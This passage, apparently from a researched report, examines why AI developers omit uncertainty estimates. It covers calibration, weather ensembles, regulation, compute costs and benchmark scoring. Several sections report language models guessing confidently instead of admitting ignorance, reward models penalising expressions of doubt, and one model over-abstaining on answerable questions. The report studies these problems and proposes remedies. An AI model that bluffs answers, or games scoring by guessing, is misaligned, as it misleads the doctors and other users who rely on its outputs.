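The largest companies' general-purpose models have offered less. In 2025, OpenAI and Google let developers request token probabilities from some of their models, while Anthropic's interface for Claude did not provide them. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.2, released that December, supported them only with reasoning switched off. This makes them unavailable for many of the difficult tasks for which a developer would want an uncertainty estimate.

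Developers have sometimes published calibration results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included them for a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 in the original model to 0.074 after the further training that turned it into an assistant, so the version people used was less well calibrated. These results provide little evidence about calibration on free-text answers, where the model does not choose from four options.

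Outside researchers, including She et al. and Rabanser et al., have tested newer models, but only on tasks they chose. Someone reading a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, should look for the number of runs behind each score, how much the runs differed, and calibration on tasks similar to the intended use, because an average benchmark score includes none of these.

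### Weather forecasting as a contrast

Weather services have long included uncertainty in their forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies national weather services, has issued ensemble forecasts since 1992. A weather ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period, not a set of separately trained models. ECMWF simulates the atmosphere about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, because nobody can measure the current weather exactly. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict heavy rain, the estimated probability of heavy rain is 30%.

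In July 2025, ECMWF began to run an AI ensemble alongside its physical one. The AI ensemble replaces the physical simulation with a neural network trained on decades of past weather. Each run receives random noise as an input, so the network can produce many different forecasts from the same starting point. This variation is deliberate, and the network learns during training how much the forecasts should differ.

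The training uses a version of the continuous ranked probability score. For $M$ forecasts $x_i$ and an observed value $y$, the basic form is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i - x_j|$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the average error, and the second subtracts a credit for differences between the forecasts. Suppose three forecasts give temperatures of 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the thermometer reads 21. The average error is 1.67 and the credit is 0.89, for a score of 0.78. Three identical forecasts of 20 degrees would score 1.00, although the mean forecast is the same. If the thermometer had read 20, the identical forecasts would have scored 0 and the varied ones 0.44. A network therefore gets the best average score when its forecasts vary about as much as the real weather varies around what the network can predict.

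Weather forecasters check that an ensemble's probabilities are calibrated and that its average forecast has larger errors when its members disagree more. They can continue these checks for as long as the system is in use, because within days they can compare its forecasts with the observed weather in thousands of places.

The probabilities then guide decisions much as they do under Chow's rule. If gritting a road costs 5 units and leaving an icy road untreated costs 100, a council should grit whenever the probability of ice is above 5%.

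Kompa and colleagues use hurricanes to make the same comparison with medicine. Forecasters show a "cone of uncertainty" around a storm's likely path, so officials can plan evacuations across the whole area. Kompa and colleagues see most medical AI as like a forecast of a single landfall point, which would make this planning much harder. However, the cone that the US National Hurricane Center has traditionally drawn is a weaker example than it seems, because its width is based on average forecast errors over the previous five years and is the same for an erratic storm as for a predictable one. Like a device's overall accuracy, it gives the method's typical error, whereas an ensemble can show that today's storm is harder to predict than usual.

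### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medicine. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use each system's accuracy and how they measured it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, help the organisation using the system to interpret its output.

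Neither article explicitly requires an uncertainty estimate for each output. The developer of the lung-failure model, for example, could declare its overall accuracy without flagging the fifth of images on which it did much worse. A developer who knows about such images may have to describe them in the instructions, but a general warning would still leave a doctor to guess whether a particular image is one of them.

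The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Medical devices can fall into the second group, but *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* notes that the relationship between the AI Act and medical device law is still changing.

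In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance on device software that uses AI recommends what documentation a manufacturer should submit when it seeks permission to sell a device, according to an excerpt published by the consultancy Innolitics. FDA guidance is not binding, and a figure in a submission need not be shown to doctors who use the device.

The FDA is also researching ways to quantify the uncertainty in a device's individual outputs, convey it to users where appropriate and measure how it affects them. The research programme, described in the FDA's *Evaluation Methods for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, produces methods for developers and reviewers and does not set requirements. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that healthcare regulations stress reliability and transparency but rarely mention uncertainty quantification.

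Voluntary documents go further. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a framework for managing AI risks and principles for explainable AI. In 2024, the German standards body DIN published DIN SPEC 92005, which is specifically about uncertainty in machine learning. Two documents for medical researchers also cover uncertainty: DECIDE-AI, which sets out what early clinical studies of AI should report, and *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging.

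| Document | Status | What it asks for | Covers the uncertainty of each output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Declared accuracy and help with interpreting outputs | Not explicitly |
| NIST *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) | Voluntary | Performance tests that state the uncertainty of their results | Not explicitly |
| NIST *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) | Voluntary | A system that operates only within its design conditions and when it is confident enough | Yes |
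| DIN SPEC 92005 (2024) | Voluntary | Common terms and guidance for quantifying uncertainty | Yes |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting guideline | A description of how users learn about the AI's uncertainty | Yes, in studies |
| *PRIME 2.0* | Checklist for researchers | Uncertainty in a form that clinicians can interpret, such as confidence intervals | Yes, in studies |

The NIST framework calls for measures of uncertainty in performance tests, which a developer can provide by giving a confidence interval for average accuracy. A developer could do this for a system that outputs only labels, with no uncertainty estimate for each one. The NIST principle on confidence covers single outputs, but it lets the developer decide how much confidence is enough and how to test it.

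Until a binding rule covers single outputs, buyers can write their own requirements into the purchase contract. A hospital could require the probabilities behind each label, a calibration test on its own patients, and notice before the supplier changes the model. Providing the probabilities should cost the supplier little, since most classifiers already compute them.

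## Why uncertainty estimation is left out

Researchers have offered several explanations for why developers neglect uncertainty estimates: the computation required, lack of access to the model, poor tools, small benefits, scoring that rewards guessing, and the habits of people who present results. These obstacles are real, but it is much harder to show that any of them is why a particular team left the estimates out. Nobody seems to have surveyed the developers of high-risk AI systems about their reasons.

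### The cost of computing

If one network costs $T$ to train and $c$ to run on each case, an ensemble of five costs $5(T + Nc)$ over $N$ cases, which is $4(T + Nc)$ more than a single network. For an image classifier, the extra cost can be very small. Training one network on ImageNet took 3 hours in the *probly* benchmark. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, training four more would cost $36, far less than paying radiologists to label thousands of scans. For a language model that cost $100 million to train, training four more would cost $400 million, which rules out this kind of ensemble for almost everyone.

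Sampling ten answers from one language model is much cheaper. If a hospital letter has 2,000 tokens, the answer has 300, and the provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, one answer costs 0.7 cents and ten separate requests cost 7 cents. If a pharmacist's check costs $2, the nine extra answers pay for themselves once they save the pharmacist from checking about 3% of the letters, not counting the cost of comparing the answers.

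Running an agent repeatedly takes more computation, because each run may involve dozens of steps. The confidence the agent states at the end of a single run can be used instead. This takes less computation and usually worked better in tests by Li and colleagues.

Temperature scaling and token probabilities also take little compute, and a team can combine methods. If a low-compute score flags 20% of answers as doubtful and the software samples nine more answers only for those, it generates an average of $1 + 0.2 \times 9 = 2.8$ answers per question instead of ten. The drawback is that wrong answers the first score doesn't flag never get the second check.

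The computation that ensembles require can explain why a team avoids them, but not why it reports no uncertainty at all. Measuring calibration takes only the model's probabilities and the correct labels, which most researchers already have. Yet only 4 of the 60 drug-interaction studies described earlier reported calibration or any other form of uncertainty.

### Access to closed models

A team that builds on a hosted language model can use only what the provider exposes. OpenAI and Google have offered token probabilities for some of their closed models, but the restriction has affected research as well as products. Li and colleagues tested only openly available models, on the overly broad grounds that token probabilities are unavailable for closed ones. Much of the evidence on uncertainty methods comes from open models, though many products run on closed ones.

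Several of the methods described earlier need only text. In *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, Ulmer (2024) developed another, a separate model that uses the text of a question and a closed model's answer to predict how confident to be in that answer.

The restrictions are well documented, but they only limit which methods developers can use. They also can't explain why developers who own their models, as most makers of medical image classifiers do, leave out uncertainty estimates.

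### Tools and shared tests

Hofman and colleagues blame the limited use of uncertainty estimation mainly on the lack of a common way to evaluate it. They also describe code scattered across research projects, with inconsistent interfaces and undocumented settings. Each existing package that collects the methods supports only one machine-learning framework. Papers test their methods on different tasks with different measures, so a team cannot tell which method would suit its purpose. They built *probly* to solve these problems, but they do not measure how many teams gave up on uncertainty estimation because of them.

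Inconsistent vocabulary makes comparison even harder. For example, Trivedi and Nord describe researchers who treat the spread of a model's outputs as a measure of what the model has not learned. Lechuga López and colleagues blame the neglect of uncertainty estimation on a shortage of methods tailored to healthcare and too little theory about how to adapt existing ones. This is their judgement as reviewers, not a finding from hospitals.

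The closest evidence from practitioners concerns confidence in safety arguments rather than in a system's outputs. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who work on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system such as a railway signal is safe. The interviewees usually judged an argument by peer review, checklists or searching for objections, and they were wary of methods that express confidence as a number. The barriers they named to using these methods were extra work, inadequate guidance, results that depend on interpretation, and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

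Those doubts had some basis. Diemert and colleagues report that two researchers tried to reproduce published examples of numerical confidence methods and either had little success or got implausible results. The interviews covered confidence in a whole safety argument, not in single outputs of an AI system, so they show only that similar barriers exist in a neighbouring field.

Poor tools are a weak excuse for omitting the simplest methods, since temperature scaling takes only a few lines of code. Poor tools could still discourage a team from trying more than these, because choosing between 23 methods without a shared test takes time and expertise. If tools are the main barrier, more teams should use uncertainty estimation when good packages appear. Packages for single frameworks existed before *probly*, but nobody seems to have measured whether they increased its use.

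### Limited benefit

Some teams may leave out uncertainty methods because the gain is too small, and several results described earlier support that decision. On ImageNet, an ordinary network rejected its own errors almost as well as an ensemble did. In intensive care, disagreement between networks added very little information to the predicted risk. On specialist medical questions, where a warning would have been most useful, the confidence of some language models was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

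However, the first two results compare elaborate methods with an ordinary network's own probability, which is itself an uncertainty estimate. They support using this simpler estimate and don't justify a supplier reporting only the predicted label.

Even a poor estimate is arguably better than none, because people who see no uncertainty may assume there is none. For *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2019) interviewed designers who make charts for the public and for businesses. Some were afraid of giving a wrong figure for the uncertainty, but none mentioned that readers might infer even more precision from a chart with no such figure.

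Whether a poor estimate is better than none depends on what it replaces. Suppose a hospital's system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a poor estimate puts 30 of those errors among the 200 most uncertain cases. A person checks those 200 cases and corrects all 30 errors.

| What the hospital did before | Errors left before | Errors left with the weak estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checked nothing | 100 | 70 |
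| Checked 200 cases at random | 80 | 70 |
| Checked every case | 0 | 70 |

If an error costs 100 units and a check costs 5, as before, the first hospital spends 1,000 units on checks and avoids errors that would have cost 3,000. The third hospital saves 4,000 units on checks but incurs errors that cost 7,000. A weak estimate is therefore useful for deciding where to add checks, but relying on it to remove checks can be dangerous.

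The small gains from uncertainty estimation are better documented than any other obstacle in this section. But there is no evidence that most developers who leave out uncertainty estimates have tested them first. A team that has tested them on its own cases has a good reason for its choice and could publish the result.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

The explanation that has attracted the most attention applies to language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

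Part of the argument concerns where wrong answers come from. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors of this kind arise even if the training text is free of mistakes:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

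Here $\text{err}$ is the share of generated statements that are false. $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to separate valid statements from false ones in an even mixture. $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after the first stage of training. If a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, the sorting error is near one half and nearly all the birthdays it generates will be false. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

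Later stages of training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above 0.

Now let a wrong answer lose $\lambda$ points. Answering beats abstaining when

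$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the tester sets $\lambda/(1+\lambda) = t$, which gives a penalty of

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Answer only above a confidence of | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. Their rule is Chow's rule in different units. If an error has a loss of 100 and a referral has a loss of 5, a correct answer reduces the loss by 5 compared with a referral, and a wrong answer increases it by 95, which is 19 times as much.

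A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose models A and B both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. A abstains on the other 40, while B guesses and gets 10 right. Without a penalty, B scores 70 and A scores 60. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, A still scores 60, but B scores $70 - 30 = 40$.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing false claims. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no reward for abstaining in four other well-known benchmarks.

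Training can also use the same scoring. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above average, while a wrong number and an "I don't know" are both 0.25 below it, so training discourages them equally. If all eight attempts fail, they all equal the average, so training changes nothing. A model therefore does not learn to abstain even on problems it never solves.

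### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

The calculation shows that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing, but not how much of the guessing in actual models comes from the scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and poor incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. It describes how to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to recall an answer to either kind, but the honest response differs.

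Damani and colleagues improved calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, by adding a Brier penalty to the reward. This is the best experimental evidence that the reward can affect calibration, but it does not show that public benchmarks determine which rewards companies use.

Human preferences also discourage models from expressing doubt. Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one such reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human-rated texts the paper examined, raters showed a similar bias against doubt but did not prefer expressions of certainty.

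*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found that all of them penalised expressions of uncertainty, by an average of 9 to 31 percentage points. On four sets of questions, one small reward model scored a hesitant correct answer above a wrong one in only 24% to 32% of comparisons. A correction reduced the average penalty for all five models to between −4 and 2 points. Changing the benchmarks would not remove this cause of overconfident language, but developers can correct it themselves.

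*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also describes a proof that every language model hallucinates on at least one input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two claims are compatible if the proof counts an abstention as a failure to give the true answer. A model that always abstained would state nothing false but would be useless.

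Kalai and colleagues want the owners of mainstream benchmarks to state the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in every question. They argue that a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. If the threshold is stated, one model could do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* objects that this change would affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data. The harm from a wrong medical or legal answer occurs in the finished product, whose maker decides separately when the system should abstain.

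### Results when wrong answers cost points

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on subjects such as health, law and software engineering, which models must answer without searching. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains, and answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence is above 0.5. One of the benchmark's prompts, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the size of the penalty, but this prompt doesn't.

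The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The website Live in the Future lists rates for three models from spring 2026: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and newer models may behave differently.

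GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and about 37% incorrectly, for a score of about 20. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it did not get right. A confidence threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a penalty of 19 points per wrong answer, and with that penalty the same answers would score $57 - 19 \times 37 = -646$, far below the 0 points for never answering. The model might have abstained more often if its prompt had stated that penalty. The questions are deliberately difficult, so the result does not predict the model's error rate on everyday work, but it shows that a model with a high accuracy score can still fall far short of what a high-risk use requires.

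The gap between 86% and 36% is also evidence that benchmark scoring is not a complete explanation. The three companies compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet their models differ greatly in how often they guess. The companies' training choices probably explain part of the difference.

Penalties can also make a model abstain too often. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested small open models on questions they were expected to answer and on others where they should abstain. Qwen3-8B had a perfect score for abstaining where it should, but it also abstained on 36% of the questions it was expected to answer. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. Qwen3.5-9B was better balanced, scoring 92% for appropriate abstention and abstaining unnecessarily only 6% of the time. A test that reports only hallucinations would rank Qwen3-8B first, although a hospital using it would have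 to refer many cases unnecessarily.

### Habits and pressures in organisations

People left out uncertainty long before language models existed. Hullman examined 612 charts that leading news and statistics organisations published online in February 2019. Of these, 449 presented data from which readers would draw conclusions, and only 14 showed any uncertainty.

She then surveyed 90 people who make charts for others. About three quarters had shown uncertainty at least once in the past year, but over a third did so in 10% or fewer of their charts. Nearly half had planned or tried to include it in a chart and then left it out. They could give several reasons:

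| Reason for leaving uncertainty out | Respondents, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers | 53 |
| Had no access to information about the uncertainty | 40 |
| Did not know how to calculate it | 22 |
| Did not want the data to seem questionable | 15 |

The second and third reasons match the explanations based on access and tools. These designers often worked with results that someone else had calculated, much as a hospital works with the output of a supplier's model.

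In Hullman's 13 interviews, designers described a chart as a way to convey one clear message, and uncertainty as something that obscures it. To make sure the message was sound, they relied on checks that readers never saw, done by themselves or by the analysts they worked with. Hullman also quotes a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office: "The client needs a point." Leaving uncertainty out had also become normal. One survey respondent explained that politicians would reject more careful charts because other analysts never describe uncertainty, so an honest chart looks less valid than theirs.

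Most of the people surveyed nevertheless thought that charts should show uncertainty more often. Hullman recruited them through Twitter, so they may have cared about the subject more than most designers do. Her study provides direct evidence of why people say they omit uncertainty, which the other explanations lack. But it covers charts, not AI, and the reasons people give may not be their actual reasons.

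The most common reason for leaving out uncertainty estimates is fear of confusing people. The experiments with verbal hedges described earlier partly justify this fear. But prediction sets did help people, so the fear is a reason to test ways of displaying the estimates, or to route cases without showing people the estimates, before giving up on them.

Referral workload may also put off buyers. If software refers 200 of 1,000 scans a day and each takes five minutes to read, the hospital needs almost 17 more hours of radiologists' time every day. The hospital notices the extra work immediately but doesn't see the errors that referral prevents. If radiologists already read every scan, as in the breast-screening simulations, referring only the uncertain ones reduces their workload. Nobody seems to have measured how often workload leads buyers to reject a product that refers uncertain cases.

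Some designers in Hullman's study feared being blamed if their uncertainty estimates were wrong. Fear of legal liability could also discourage developers from showing uncertainty. If software recorded a confidence of 60% in a diagnosis that proved wrong, a patient's lawyer could ask why no doctor had checked the diagnosis. Hiding a known doubt might be just as hard to defend in court. Fear of liability is a plausible explanation, but there seems to be no study of how often it affects what developers show.

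### Weather forecasting and the remedies

Ensemble weather forecasting has succeeded despite some of the obstacles used to explain why uncertainty estimation is left out of AI systems. It provides the strongest evidence against the claim that the extra computation is an absolute barrier, since ECMWF runs about 50 simulations for each ensemble forecast. It also weakens the claim that people can't use probabilities, because they use these forecasts to make practical decisions.

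Weather forecasting's success with uncertainty estimation fits the explanations based on benefit, standards and incentives. Quick feedback lets forecasters show that the extra computation is worthwhile, and they have shared scores that reward honest uncertainty estimates. The example provides little evidence about the access explanation, because ECMWF runs its own model. With only one example, and all these advantages occurring together, we can't tell which matters most.

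Each explanation suggests a different remedy:

| Explanation | Remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Start with a cheap score and sample more answers only when it is doubtful | Developers |
| Access | Make token probabilities a condition of purchase, or use methods that need only text | Buyers and model providers |
| Tools and standards | Agree on test data, measures and terms for each kind of use | Research groups and standards bodies |
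| Limited benefit | Compare each method with the ordinary probability and publish the result | Developers and hospitals |
| Scoring that rewards guessing | State a penalty for errors in benchmarks, and use one in training | Benchmark owners and model developers |
| Bias against expressions of doubt | Test reward models for it and correct them | Model developers |
| Demand for a single answer | Keep the simple display, but refer uncertain cases behind the scenes | Product designers |
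| Referral workload | Set a limit on referrals and budget for the staff | Hospitals and other users |
| Fear of liability | Write down in advance which cases a person must check | Users, with legal advice |

Hospitals could also get feedback on a model's estimates, as weather forecasters do on theirs. A hospital can store the model's probability for every scan, add the final diagnosis when it is known, and compare the two every few months. Storing the probabilities takes almost no effort, but tracing diagnoses takes staff time, and some take years to emerge. The records would show whether the estimates are accurate enough to use, and at which threshold. Sharing them could also give researchers the common test data they lack.
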